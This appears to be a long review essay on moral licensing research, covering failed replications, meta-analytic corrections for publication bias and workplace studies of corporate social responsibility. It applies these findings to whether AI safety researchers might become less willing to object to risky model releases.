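This experiment comes closest of the original ones to testing whether simply feeling like a good person makes people behave worse. A safety researcher who often reflects on how worthwhile her job is would be in a similar state of mind. The failed replications give no reason to think that this makes her less generous or cooperative, but they don't rule it out, because the writing task was weak.

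### Green shopping and endorsing Obama

Mazar and Zhong (2010) reported that people who had bought environmentally friendly products later cheated more and were less generous. This fits the moral credits explanation better than the moral credentials one. If the result holds, good behaviour in one part of life could loosen people's standards in another, which would be disturbing for anyone doing ethical work.

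Urban, Bahník and Kohlová tried three times to find the effect and published their results in 2019. According to Xiao and colleagues, who review these attempts, some followed the original very closely and others tested the idea differently, and participants were no more likely to cheat after green consumption. In 2021 Urban, Bahník and Kohlová also reported no evidence that environmentally friendly behaviour licensed environmentally harmful behaviour. This result is more relevant to AI companies because the good deeds and the suspected lapse there also belong to the same domain, the safety of AI.

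Effron, Cameron and Monin (2009) found that people who'd had the chance to endorse Barack Obama for president were then more likely to favour a White job applicant. Giurge, Lin and Effron (2021) looked for a similar effect with women in the 2020 Democratic primary, and found that Democrats who endorsed a woman over male candidates were no more inclined to favour men for a stereotypically masculine job. Effron worked on both studies, so the failure is unlikely to be due to hostility to the theory or unfamiliarity with the method. But the second study tested a different kind of prejudice, with different candidates and at a different political moment. It shows that the Obama result doesn't readily extend to other candidates, and doesn't establish whether the original finding was correct.

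### A random sample of the literature

Researchers tend to replicate studies that are famous, easy to run or suspicious, so the failures described so far might give a misleading picture of licensing research as a whole. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing studies at random. Kristin Donnelly presented the results in 2024, but a full paper doesn't seem to have followed, so the details have probably had less outside scrutiny than those in the registered report.

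The team started with 224 articles that appeared in a 2015 meta-analysis or a 2016 review, or that cited the meta-analysis. Two people checked each article for experiments that tried to induce licensing and could be run online, which left about 110 studies from 53 papers. The team put the papers in random order and assigned them to 22 students in a doctoral seminar on open science at Berkeley. If a paper contained several suitable studies, they picked one at random. Each student repeated one study, following a plan registered in advance and using about two and a half times the original sample size, and a second student checked the survey and analysis.

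The selected studies varied widely. In one, Christians prayed before deciding whether to donate to charity. In another, participants learned that lottery money came from either a state agency or a casino. The outcomes ranged from buying a luxury to identifying a White suspect in a crime. Some studies had separate predictions for different conditions, so the team counted 25 findings.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
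|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8 percent consists of two findings, one of which was only marginally significant. The effects were smaller than the original ones in 80 percent of cases. They went in the same direction in 64 percent, but about half would have matched in direction by chance if there were no effect. The five consistency results are harder to attribute to chance. They came from studies of charitable giving and environmental behaviour, and two came from the same paper.

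The one clear licensing success was a 2020 study by Berger and colleagues on dishonest income reporting. People who earned money through a platform with a social purpose reported less of their taxable income. This is closer to a safety researcher's position than most of the experiments are, because the participants earned money from something good. But one success among 25 findings could easily be due to chance.

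Donnelly and colleagues also estimated that the typical original study had an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size that the replications found. If the true effects are that small, it is very unlikely that 73 percent of honestly reported findings would show licensing. Selective publication, or choosing among several analyses after seeing the data, could explain why so many published findings do.

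The audit is better evidence against large effects than against small ones. Xiao and colleagues cite an average of about 131 participants per effect in this literature. A replication with two and a half times as many would have only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of 0.14, the size in *Many Labs 3*. The audit also excluded studies that had to be run in person, and some materials may have lost their original meaning. The team left one replication out of the main count for that reason. Donnelly and colleagues recommend that researchers establish a single reliable demonstration of licensing before extending the idea further.

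### From a questionnaire to a career

In most of these experiments the good deed took a few minutes and the opportunity to lapse came in the same session, whereas safety work can last for years. If trivial deeds had reliably licensed lapses, there would be good reason to worry about substantial ones. But substantial deeds could still license lapses even though trivial ones didn't reliably do so. A researcher may draw much more moral standing from her vocation than from ticking a box beside the best applicant's name. She may also identify with it more strongly, which according to several theories would make her behave more consistently.

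The stakes were also low. Nobody got or lost a job at the cement company, and the 940 Americans in the donation study were deciding how much to give from a $10 bonus that only ten of them would win. It is hard to say what a shift of 0.13 points on a seven-point scale would mean for a real decision. For a rough estimate, suppose half the researchers at a company would object to an early release, and their willingness to object follows a bell curve. If safety work reduced that willingness by 0.14 standard deviations, about 44 percent would still object. Losing six objectors per hundred researchers could matter in a close dispute, but it would not silence a safety team. It is unknown whether the effect would be as large outside the laboratory.

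The participants also had no employer and no relevant expertise. They imagined being managers or police chiefs, whereas Ruth knows what her tests measure and will see her colleagues again on Friday. Her expertise could help her recognise that a missing test is serious or come up with a convincing reason why it isn't.

The experiments' lack of an employer may be a more serious problem. Feeling licensed doesn't give people a motive, and a student gains nothing from favouring a man for an imaginary sales job, so students may have little motive to act on even when they feel licensed. The experiments could therefore underestimate licensing at work, where people like Ruth have reasons to go along with their employer. But they also leave out things that restrain employees, such as professional duties, written rules and colleagues who expect a safety researcher to object.

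The type of lapse also differs. Credentials made people in Monin and Miller's experiments more willing to voice an opinion that might look bad, whereas acquiescence mostly means keeping quiet. Which opinions look bad depends on one's colleagues. In an office where everyone worries about AI risk, Ruth might need credentials before she could comfortably say that the launch should go ahead. If most of her colleagues want to ship, her record might instead make it easier to say that the launch should wait.

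## What the meta-analyses find

Since 2015, five teams have pooled many experiments to estimate how large licensing is on average, which failed replications of particular experiments don't show. The first two teams put the effect at just over 0.3. Later teams tried to allow for missing studies, which lowered their overall estimates to between about zero and 0.18. The most recent team found a larger effect only in a small set of experiments in which someone saw what the participants did.

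The meta-analyses include many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. None of them includes an estimate of moral licensing among staff at AI organizations.

### The first two estimates

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect size of *d* = 0.31. Of the factors they tested, only publication status was related to the size of the effect, with published studies showing larger effects than unpublished ones. They concluded that licensing experiments needed many more participants than the average of 81 in the studies they reviewed.

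In *Moral licensing: a culture-moderated meta-analysis*, Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017) pooled 106 results and found an average effect of 0.32. They took 34 of those results from the 2015 analysis, so it isn't surprising that the two averages match.

In Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch's data, the average effect was 0.49 in published results and 0.09 in unpublished ones. But they doubted that publication itself mattered, because the gap disappeared once they allowed for where each study took place and what its control group did. The licensing effect averaged 0.51 in North America and 0.24 in Western Europe. Results from South-East Asia averaged −0.37, which indicates consistency rather than licensing.

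But region and publication status are hard to separate in this dataset. All 52 North American results came from published articles, while 35 of the 44 European ones were unpublished. North Americans may be more prone to licensing, or null results from North American studies may be missing. The South-East Asian average comes from five measures of a single sample of 111 people in Thailand.

The average effect also varied with the control group, from 0.23 when that group did something neutral to 0.64 when it did or recalled something bad. The lower figure is the fairer measure of licensing because the higher one includes moral cleansing.

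Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch also calculated that it would take 4,531 unpublished null results to make their average effect statistically non-significant. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, explain that this number isn't reassuring because the calculation assumes that the unpublished results average zero. If licensing did not exist and journals had selected the positive results, the unpublished ones would average less than zero, and far fewer of them would make the overall effect non-significant.

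Kuper and Bott also found mistakes in the data. One result of about 0.5 appeared twice, as 3.2 and 3.5, because the original article had labelled its standard errors as standard deviations. Four other results concerned vicarious licensing, which is a different effect. After they corrected the errors and merged results from the same participants, 76 results remained, with an average of 0.27 before any adjustment for missing studies.

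### Estimating what is missing

When studies go unpublished, the published ones show signs that some are missing. Kuper and Bott used two methods, which look for different signs.

PET-PEESE uses the relation between studies' sizes and their results to correct for unpublished studies. If researchers published everything, the results of small studies would vary more than those of large ones but have the same average. If small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished, the remaining small studies will show larger effects than the large ones do. In the PET step, the analyst fits a line relating each study's result to its standard error (its margin of chance error, which shrinks as the sample grows). The line's value at a standard error of zero is the estimated effect for a study so large that chance plays no part. If that estimate differs significantly from zero, the analyst fits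 the line again in the PEESE step using the square of the standard error, which is more accurate when a real effect exists.

For the licensing studies, the line was approximately:

predicted *d* = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error

A study with 40 people in each of two groups has a standard error of about 0.22, so the line predicts an effect of 0.25. With 500 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.06 and the predicted effect is 0.04. The corrected estimate is the line's value at a standard error of zero, which is −0.05. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.16, so it is compatible with no licensing effect.

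Analysts use a selection model to check for a shortage of results that miss the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The model jointly estimates the average effect, how much the true effect varies between studies, and how likely a non-significant result is to be published compared with a significant one. Suppose there are 40 significant results and 20 non-significant ones, and the model estimates that non-significant results were half as likely to be published. The 20 then count roughly as if they were 40, which lowers the average. Kuper and Bott's selection model gave an average effect of 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29.

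The estimates −0.05 and 0.18 have quite different implications, and each method has known weaknesses. PET-PEESE treats any link between small samples and large effects as a sign of missing studies, but the link can also arise because researchers who correctly expect a large effect may recruit only the few people they need to detect it. Kuper and Bott think this is unlikely for licensing, since hardly anyone knows what makes the effect large or small. PET-PEESE can also overcorrect, particularly when researchers have tried several analyses and reported the one that showed an effect.

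The selection model depends on choosing the right cut-off. Kuper and Bott first used the standard *p*-value of 0.05, meaning that a result at least that extreme would occur one time in twenty if there were no effect. But licensing researchers have sometimes counted *p*-values between 0.05 and 0.10 as support. When Kuper and Bott moved the cut-off to values between 0.10 and 0.30, the estimated effect fell to about 0.05 or lower. This result is only suggestive, because they tried the new cut-offs after seeing that the two methods disagreed. They also had to average several outcomes from some experiments, whereas the original researchers may have needed only one significant outcome to publish. Their simulations showed that this mismatch can also leave a selection model's estimate too high.

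The two methods' estimates differ mostly for North American studies, where they were −0.13 and 0.31, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. For European studies, the estimates were 0.10 and 0.11. Kuper and Bott conclude that the average effect is very small and that 0.18 may still be too high, though they don't claim the effect is zero.

The two intervals for the full dataset overlap between 0.06 and 0.16. Kuper and Bott give the effect in the large multi-university replication as 0.15, which is within that range, and they did not include that replication in their analysis. Later replications also supported a PET-PEESE estimate for ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use. The conventional average effect was 0.62, but the PET-PEESE estimate was about zero, and large replications then found no effect.

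### Doing wrong and failing to do good

The early analyses had another weakness, which correcting for publication bias could not fix. They included only experiments in which the researchers had predicted licensing. They left out foot-in-the-door experiments, which have much the same design, because the researchers who ran those expected consistency.

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) included any experiment that randomly assigned people to a good deed or a control condition and then measured a second moral act. It pooled 217 results from 31,242 people, including foot-in-the-door studies dating back to 1972. The average effect was 0.04, which did not differ significantly from zero. The researchers attach little meaning to this average because it combines two bodies of research that usually find opposite effects.

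The results differed according to what the second act was:

| Second act | Number of results | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing something bad, such as cheating or discriminating | 67 | 0.25 |
| Doing something good, such as donating, outside foot-in-the-door studies | 109 | 0.03 |
| Agreeing to a larger good deed in a foot-in-the-door study | 37 | −0.44 |

Good deeds were followed by more wrongdoing, but not by less generosity. In the foot-in-the-door studies, they led to clear consistency.

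At an AI company, approving a release too early would be closer to wrongdoing, while failing to speak up in a meeting would be closer to withholding a good deed. Taken at face value, the table suggests that safety work might license approving the release but not staying silent. However, the same conduct often fits both descriptions, and an employee can choose whichever description is more comfortable.

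However, the effect on wrongdoing may not be real. Plots of the results showed no obvious gap where null studies should have been, but PET-PEESE showed that smaller studies had larger effects. Correcting for this reduced the estimate from 0.25 to −0.04, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.18. Licensing had looked reliable only in this condition, and the corrected estimate is compatible with no effect.

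Ferguson and colleagues found no significant difference between real and hypothetical good deeds once they accounted for which studies used the foot-in-the-door method. Before that adjustment, experiments with real deeds averaged −0.16, or consistency, and those with hypothetical deeds averaged 0.17. Every foot-in-the-door study uses a real deed, so the unadjusted difference is little reassurance for safety researchers, whose good deeds are real. Rotella and colleagues, who searched specifically for licensing studies, found an average of 0.26 for real deeds.

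Neither figure is much evidence about deeds that go on for years. Ferguson and colleagues excluded experiments that measured the second act in a separate session, because participants might have done other good or bad things in between. A safety researcher does many such things between joining a company and deciding whether to object to a release.

### Licensing in front of other people

Rotella and colleagues wanted to know whether licensing depends on other people watching, which it should if it works through reputation but not if it works through self-image. They did not aim for a better overall average, because they thought the experiments differed too much for one number to be useful.

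The team gathered 155 results from 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Two people read the descriptions of the methods and rated how closely participants were observed. They counted participants who answered alone or online as unobserved, those in a shared laboratory or classroom as partly observed, and those who gave their answers directly to the experimenter as explicitly observed. The raters agreed closely, but 35 studies gave too little information to classify.

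| Observation | Results | People | *g* before correction | *g* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others present, but not watching directly | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The correction uses robust Bayesian averaging, which avoids having to choose between PET-PEESE and a selection model. Rotella and colleagues ran 36 models, covering every combination of whether licensing exists, whether the true effect varies between studies, and nine ways of handling missing studies. The nine ways were to assume that no studies were missing, to use PET or PEESE, or to use one of six selection models. The final estimate is an average of all 36 models, with more weight given to those that better predicted the data. One drawback is that the method treats several results from one experiment as if they were independent.

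The method also produces a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the results if licensing occurs divided by their probability if it doesn't. For explicitly observed participants, the factor was 9.14. Someone who began with even odds would now be about 90 percent confident that licensing occurs, and someone who began at 20 percent because of the failed replications would now be at about 70 percent. For unobserved participants, the factor was 0.11, which is about equally strong evidence against licensing.

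The article is inconsistent about some of these figures. For unobserved participants, the text gives a Bayes factor of 0.36, but the abstract and summary table give 0.11. For all the experiments together, the table gives an effect of −0.02 and a Bayes factor of 0.46, which is slight evidence against licensing, while the text gives −0.08 and 1.37. The figures above come from the abstract and table. The table is also internally inconsistent, because it puts the probability of an effect in unobserved participants at 26 percent, which matches a Bayes factor of 0.36, while a factor of 0.11 would imply 10 percent. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding, because both Bayes factors for unobserved participants are evidence against licensing in private, and the figure of 9.14 is the same throughout.

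The 95 percent interval for explicitly observed participants runs from 0.00 to 0.79. It includes zero because the models without any licensing still hold about 10 percent of the weight. No effect therefore remains a real possibility, and the size of any effect is very uncertain. When the team repeated the analysis with six other sets of starting assumptions, the estimates ranged from 0.22 to 0.47. Five of the six analyses still supported licensing, and one slightly supported its absence.

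### Is it really about reputation?

Other comparisons in the same data fit the reputation account. Before correction, experiments conducted in person averaged 0.30 and those conducted online 0.09. When Rotella and colleagues considered observation, location and publication together, explicit observation was still associated with more licensing, but location no longer made a difference. They suggest that a lack of observation could explain the failed replications, many of which took place online. If so, moving the experiments online removed the audience that caused licensing, and the failed replications don't disprove the effect.

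Another possible explanation is sample size. The unobserved experiments had about 219 people per result, the partly observed ones 83, and the explicitly observed ones 50. The largest effects came from the smallest studies, a pattern that missing studies would produce. As a rough check, Kuper and Bott's line predicts effects of about 0.13, 0.25 and 0.34 for studies of these sizes if observation had no influence. The actual averages before correction were 0.13, 0.27 and 0.65. On this calculation, sample size could account for almost all the difference between the first two groups and about half of the effect in the third.

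This check is crude because it uses average sample sizes and a line that Kuper and Bott fitted to an earlier dataset. The larger effects in small studies could also be real. Face-to-face experiments take more work, so they tend to be small, and if an audience does produce licensing, they will show larger effects. PET-PEESE would then wrongly attribute the difference to missing studies. Rotella and colleagues compared observation, location and publication without including sample size, so their comparison can't show which explanation is right. Their Bayesian correction does account for sample size within the explicitly observed group, and it reduced the effect only from 0.65 to 0.51. But that group has only eleven results, so it is difficult to tell whether any are missing.

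After correction, there was also no sign of licensing among people who were merely in the same room as others, though reputation might matter at least a little in a classroom, where a neighbour could glance over. Ferguson and colleagues made a related comparison between experiments that tried to make the good deed and the second act seem to have separate audiences and experiments that didn't. A good reputation is useful only with people who know about the good deed, so licensing should be stronger with a single audience. The averages were 0.04 for one audience and −0.09 for two, and the difference was not significant. However, they counted every experiment that didn't try to separate the audiences as having one audience, and presumably nobody was watching in many of those.

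The evidence for the reputation account is also correlational, because nobody randomly assigned which of the 115 experiments had an audience. Those with an audience may have differed in other ways, such as by using more engaging tasks or holding people's attention better. Rotella and colleagues acknowledge this and did not rate the quality of the studies. According to them, only one experiment had directly tested reputation as a cause, and it had too few participants. They recommend large preregistered experiments in which the same observers see both the good deed and the later choice.

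If the reputation account is correct, the effect of 0.51 may be a better guide to behavior at work than the estimate for people alone at a computer. Ruth's colleagues know about her three years of testing and would see her approve the release. But they know her well, whereas participants and observers in these experiments were mostly strangers. Rotella and colleagues mention one study that found licensing among friends, so familiarity may not prevent it.

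If the reputation account is right, there is also less to worry about. It explains why someone might be less careful in front of colleagues who already respect her, but gives no reason to expect her private beliefs to change. Ruth could sign on Thursday and remain just as alarmed about the speed of the industry. If she stopped questioning the acceleration, even to herself, that would need some other cause, and the corrected estimate for licensing in private is about zero.

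### Ambiguity and the two theories of licensing

The credential model predicts more licensing when the second act is ambiguous. Rotella and colleagues had raters judge how much each act revealed about a person's character. Before correction, the average effect was 0.18 for acts that were hardly ambiguous (cheating for a larger payment), 0.15 for somewhat ambiguous acts (donating to charity), 0.13 for moderately ambiguous acts (faking an illness to attend a concert), and 0.27 for highly ambiguous acts (choosing a White applicant over an equally qualified Black one). The most ambiguous acts showed the largest effect, as the model predicts, but chance could easily produce differences of this size. Whether the good deed and the second act belonged to the same domain also made no significant difference.

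Ferguson and colleagues tested both models more directly. Because they assumed that failing to do good is more ambiguous than doing wrong, they predicted that moral credentials would work best when someone withholds a good deed in the same domain as the earlier one. The average effect in these experiments was −0.16, meaning that people tended to behave more consistently instead of licensing themselves. For moral credits, they predicted licensing except where a plain wrong in the same domain would make the person look like a hypocrite. They found the reverse, with an average effect of 0.25 in experiments where hypocrisy should have prevented licensing and −0.03 in the others.

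Those tests depend on a questionable measure of ambiguity. Monin and Miller designed their question about the police job so that a participant could recommend a White officer to protect a Black one from hostile colleagues, but Ferguson and colleagues had classified that choice as plainly wrong. They therefore re-rated the wrongful acts by whether each had a plausible innocent explanation. With the new ratings, every average was between −0.06 and 0.02, and none was significant. Only five results now met the conditions for hypocrisy, too few to show much.

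The raters in both analyses may also have seen an act differently from the people who performed it. So the findings don't refute either model of licensing, but they leave little reason to rely on either. An AI company therefore can't assume that its staff are safe from licensing when a release is clearly reckless, or especially prone to it when the evidence about an AI model is unclear.

### What effects of this size would mean

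The pooled estimates show why so many licensing experiments were hard to interpret. Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists, which is called 80 percent power. For two groups of equal size and the usual two-sided test, the number of people needed is approximately:

people per group = 15.7 / *d*²

If *d* is 0.31, each group needs about 163 people, or 326 in total. The average study in the 2015 meta-analysis had a quarter of that total, which gave it less than a one in three chance of detecting such an effect. If *d* is 0.18, each group needs about 485 people, or 970 in total. Kuper and Bott give a lower total of 766 because they assume a one-sided test, which can detect licensing but not consistency. With a two-sided test, a study of AI safety researchers would need nearly as many of them as there were employees, from all kinds of teams, who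 signed the July statement on pacing.

The earlier example of researchers deciding whether to object to a release illustrates what these effects might mean inside a company. In this example, 50 out of 100 researchers would object without licensing, and safety work shifts their willingness to object by *d* standard deviations.

| Effect (*d*) | Where the estimate comes from | People needed per group | Objectors out of 100 |
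|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | The 2015 meta-analysis, uncorrected | 163 | 38 |
| 0.18 | Kuper and Bott, selection model | 485 | 43 |
| −0.05 | Kuper and Bott, PET-PEESE | 6,280 | 52 |

The last column is an illustration and not a forecast, since it applies results from brief experiments to years of safety work.

The interval around the estimate of 0.18 corresponds to between 39 and 48 objectors, and the interval around −0.05 to between 44 and 60. The estimate of 0.51 for explicitly observed people would leave 31 of 50 objectors, a loss that could change the outcome of a dispute, but its interval extends from 21 to 50.

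The average may also be a poor guide to any single workplace. Rotella and colleagues found that the true effect varies a good deal between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 after correction. If the average is about zero, 95 percent of settings would have effects between about −0.33 and 0.33. In the example, the number of objectors could then range from 37 to 63, so safety work could make staff noticeably quieter at one company and more outspoken at another.

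## Studies of employees and their employers

Most licensing experiments last a few minutes and involve no employer, so studies of people at work should be a better guide to what happens inside a company. Several involve real pay and real misconduct, but the studies mostly measure lapses that harm the employer, such as claiming money for work that nobody did. If safety staff go along with risky AI development, that suits their employer, and any harm falls on other people.

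An employee who feels free to cheat her company won't necessarily feel free to let it endanger the public. Loyalty could even have opposite effects on the two. An employee who feels she owes her company something will be less likely to exaggerate her working hours, but perhaps more likely to approve a risky release. None of these studies measured whether staff speak up about harm their employer does to others, which would be the most useful thing to measure.

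### When the employer does good

Corporate social responsibility is the good a company does for society or the environment beyond what its business requires. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 people and found that 24 percent more of them shirked their main duties when the employer introduced corporate social responsibility (an increase from 25 workers in 100 to 31, for example). List and Momeni think the workers felt they were doing good and so allowed themselves to misbehave in another way. The misconduct benefited the workers, who saved themselves effort at the firm's expense.

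The result may depend on how the employer described its good deed. In an earlier version of the study, workers read that the employer would donate a percentage of its wage bill to UNICEF's education programmes "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, note that the effect was statistically significant only when the message included that phrase. They object that companies rarely talk like this and that the phrase seems designed to produce licensing. The objection has some force, but an effect can be significant with one wording and not with another even when its size is similar. Because the phrase also made the donation partly the workers' own good deed, the result may be more relevant to safety researchers, who do the good work themselves, than to engineers who only hear about it.

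Burbano and Chiles ran an experiment with 697 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. The workers were hired to make five market research calls for an eyewear company. Some read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in a developing country for every pair it sold, and others read that customers got a second pair free. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers and gave each worker a unique extension number to read out, so they could tell who had left a voicemail. They also made sure that nobody answered, so any survey answers that workers reported, for a bonus of 25 cents each, were invented. For example, one worker reported that a household bought cheap frames because the kids kept breaking them.

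More than 60 percent of the workers misreported something. After adjustment for differences between workers, those at the charitable company falsely reported 0.65 fewer of their five voicemails on average. Signing an honour code reduced the number by 0.54. The charity therefore had the opposite effect from licensing. But it made no difference to false bonus claims, the more blatant lie, and without the adjustment its effect on voicemails narrowly missed statistical significance.

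Burbano and Chiles (2022) report a larger experiment that suggests the same thing in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*. They paid 3,907 workers to enter information on five websites and offered a bonus for optional phone calls. Some workers first read about the employer's ethical values, some about its social and environmental commitments, and some about neither. About half also read that the employer might check their work.

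| What workers read | Shirked on at least one website | Claimed a false bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| Ethical values | 20.4% | 7.6% |
| Social and environmental values | 18.8% | 8.7% |
| Warning of checks only | 19.8% | 6.9% |
| Ethical values and warning | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Social and environmental values and warning | 18.5% | 6.0% |

Every other group behaved better than the workers who read neither a message nor a warning, though chance could explain several of the differences. Each message about values reduced shirking by about three percentage points after adjustment for workers' characteristics. The messages added little when workers also expected checks. Burbano and Chiles suggest that this is because the warning made workers feel less trusted. Of the workers who read the warning, 72 percent agreed that the employer trusted its workers, compared with 78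 percent of those who did not read it.

These workers were alone at their computers, and most had little reason to think that anyone could catch them. If licensing works through reputation, the experiments by Burbano and Chiles and by List and Momeni were poorly suited to detecting it, though List and Momeni still found an effect. The two teams' results conflict, and only Burbano and Chiles tested messages similar to what companies usually say about themselves. On balance, there is little reason to expect an employer's good works to make its staff cheat it.

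### Obligation to the employer

Burbano and Chiles also surveyed about 200 full-time American employees to learn why a company's good works might improve behaviour. The employees imagined doing the eyewear job for a boss who couldn't check their calls. Those who read about the donated glasses were not significantly more likely to agree that they would be doing good by working there. The company's good deed therefore didn't noticeably give them the higher moral standing that licensing requires.

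Employees who read about the charity and believed the company was doing good said they would feel worse about lying to it and would be less likely to misreport calls. Those who read the same message but weren't convinced said they would be more likely to misreport. This part of the evidence is fairly weak because participants said how likely they were to cheat before they gave their opinion of the employer, so some may have criticized the employer to excuse what they had just admitted.

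A sense of obligation helps a company that wants honest timesheets, but it may not help anyone who wants the staff to resist the company. An employee who feels bad about letting down a company she believes in may find it harder to delay a launch. Burbano and Chiles deliberately studied only misconduct that harms the organisation, and they mention that other researchers have studied misconduct that benefits it. Their results count against licensing as an explanation of shirking, but they are consistent with good employers having more compliant staff.

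Other field experiments suggest that people do more for an employer with a social purpose. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, told some prospective workers in two online marketplaces about an employer's social responsibility. In one marketplace, the message only marginally reduced the average wage they demanded, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have wanted. In the other, people who read the message asked for 44 percent less, on average, for the same job.

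People may also work harder when their work benefits a charity. In an online experiment in *Corporate Philanthropy and Productivity*, a donation to a charity of the participant's choice increased productivity by 13 percent. It didn't matter whether the donation was a fixed sum or depended on the participant's output. Participants who started out slow improved by 30 percent, while those who were already fast didn't respond. An AI company whose social mission had a similar effect on its capabilities engineers would build powerful systems faster, even if none of the engineers felt licensed to do anything wrong.

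Closeness to the employer may be part of the reason. Burbano's *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* found that gig workers felt closer to an employer after learning of its charitable giving, especially if they had felt distant before. People who work in a company's offices every day presumably feel less distant to begin with.

List, Daniel Hedblom and Brent Hickman ran a field experiment in which a firm's social mission attracted better workers. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, presents List's research with Momeni as a warning that such programmes can also lead to worse conduct. A company could experience both effects, since one concerns who applies for a job and the other concerns how people behave once they have it. An AI company that advertises its concern for safety might attract people who care about safety more than most engineers do. Even if they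 then objected less than they otherwise would have, they could still object more than the people the company would have hired without the advertising.

### Borrowing someone else's good record

In 2011 Maryam Kouchaki reported five studies of vicarious licensing. In one, participants who learned that their group was more moral than similar groups were more willing to describe a job as better suited to White people. In another, participants whose group had earlier chosen a Hispanic applicant rated a Hispanic applicant lower for a different job. The group's record improved participants' view of their own morality even though they had done nothing good themselves, and this improved self-view statistically accounted for the harsher ratings.

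The effect in Kouchaki's studies was stronger among people who identified closely with the group. At an AI company, that would fit an engineer who tells friends that her company is the responsible one better than a contractor who could as easily work for a competitor. The comparison with similar groups also resembles how a company's staff might compare themselves with its rivals. But the studies measured prejudice in hiring, as did the Monin and Miller experiment that Xiao and colleagues could not replicate, so they need the same kind of large replication before anyone relies on them. They also did not measure whether people acted for private gain or stayed silent about an employer.

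Burbano and Chiles's experiments also tested vicarious licensing, because the good deed was the employer's, and found no sign of it, possibly because someone who does a ten-minute job for a company barely belongs to it. Kouchaki's finding on identification would then predict little licensing among gig workers and more among permanent staff. The effect may also depend on what people think of their own work. In two field studies and an experiment, working for a socially responsible organisation was associated with more helpful behaviour among employees who found their work meaningful, and with less among those who did not. By analogy, an engineer who sees her own tasks as routine would be more inclined than a safety researcher to rely on the company's reputation instead of doing good herself.

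*How Good Citizens Can Inspire Bad Leaders*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research in which people at work allowed themselves to behave badly because close colleagues had behaved well. Leaders were more susceptible if they were narcissistic or identified closely with their teams. Safety researchers could therefore make their chief executive less careful, even if they kept objecting as loudly as before. A small effect on the person who decides on a release might also matter more than the same effect on an adviser.

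*License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013) examined whether firms that acted in socially responsible ways later acted irresponsibly, such as by treating their stakeholders less ethically. Stakeholders include anyone affected by the company, so this outcome covers harm the firm causes to outsiders. Of the outcomes in these studies, it is the closest to the harm people fear from AI companies, but the study concerns firms and so offers little evidence about individual staff. According to Nealon, who wrote about the research for the University of California, firms that had behaved responsibly were more likely to behave irresponsibly later, especially under chief executives who tried to project a moral image.

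Ormiston and Wong explain this through moral credits that leaders earn and then use. But the firms weren't randomly assigned to behave responsibly, so other explanations are possible. A company that expects trouble may do good in advance to protect its reputation. Large, visible companies may have more good and harmful acts on record. The link with image-conscious chief executives fits licensing, but it also fits leaders who care more about looking moral than being moral. Even if leaders did feel licensed, the data don't show whether their staff noticed the harm and kept quiet, objected and were overruled, or never knew.

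The famous scandals present the same difficulty. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* cites Volkswagen, which reported on its substantial efforts to make its cars greener before its emissions fraud came out, and Enron, whose chief executive Kenneth Lay was a leading philanthropist before the company collapsed. Both stories have the order of events that licensing predicts. But people remember these companies because of the scandals, and nobody has a matching list of companies that published green reports or endowed professorships and then committed no fraud. The good works may also have been meant to deceive people about the company, which would be closer to safety-washing than to licensing.

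### Helpful employees

The remaining workplace research is mostly about employees' own good deeds. Organisational psychologists use "citizenship behaviour" for useful things that a job doesn't strictly require, such as staying late to cover for a sick colleague. "Counterproductive behaviour" ranges from rudeness to theft. Klotz and Bolino (2013), in *Citizenship and Counterproductive Work Behavior*, note that employees who do more of one generally do less of the other, yet the same employees often do both. They propose that helpful employees sometimes feel that their good deeds entitle them to misbehave.

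The general pattern is therefore closer to consistency than to licensing. Licensing might still explain why a good colleague occasionally behaves badly, but it doesn't make helpful people behave worse than unhelpful ones on average. A company trying to reduce misconduct would be wrong to avoid hiring helpful people.

Kai Chi Yam, Klotz and two colleagues followed up the theory in 2017. They argued that employees who help because they feel they have to end up feeling entitled, which leads them to misbehave towards colleagues and the organisation. The finding fits poorly with the idea that a deed must reveal good character before it can license anything, since giving in to pressure reveals very little about character. It fits better with the idea that people feel they are owed something. Yam and his coauthors advise managers to build a culture in which most people help, so that helping seems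 normal and gives nobody a special claim.

How far this applies to safety researchers depends on what counts as extra work. Safety work is their paid job, so an ordinary day of testing may not make them feel owed anything. If a researcher gives up three weekends in a row because her manager insists, she may well feel entitled. But she'd be more likely to claim time off or snap at her manager than to approve a dangerous model. Entitlement leads people to take things for themselves, so it doesn't explain why they would give their employer what it wants.

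Hughes, Levey and colleagues (2023), in *Doing Good to Be (Subtly) Bad*, suggest that helping others licenses only mistreatment of about the same moral weight. It could excuse being curt with a colleague, but not deliberately harming one. If they are right, everyday helpfulness wouldn't license a reckless release, but it might license failing to raise a small doubt in a meeting, and small doubts can add up over a year of releases.

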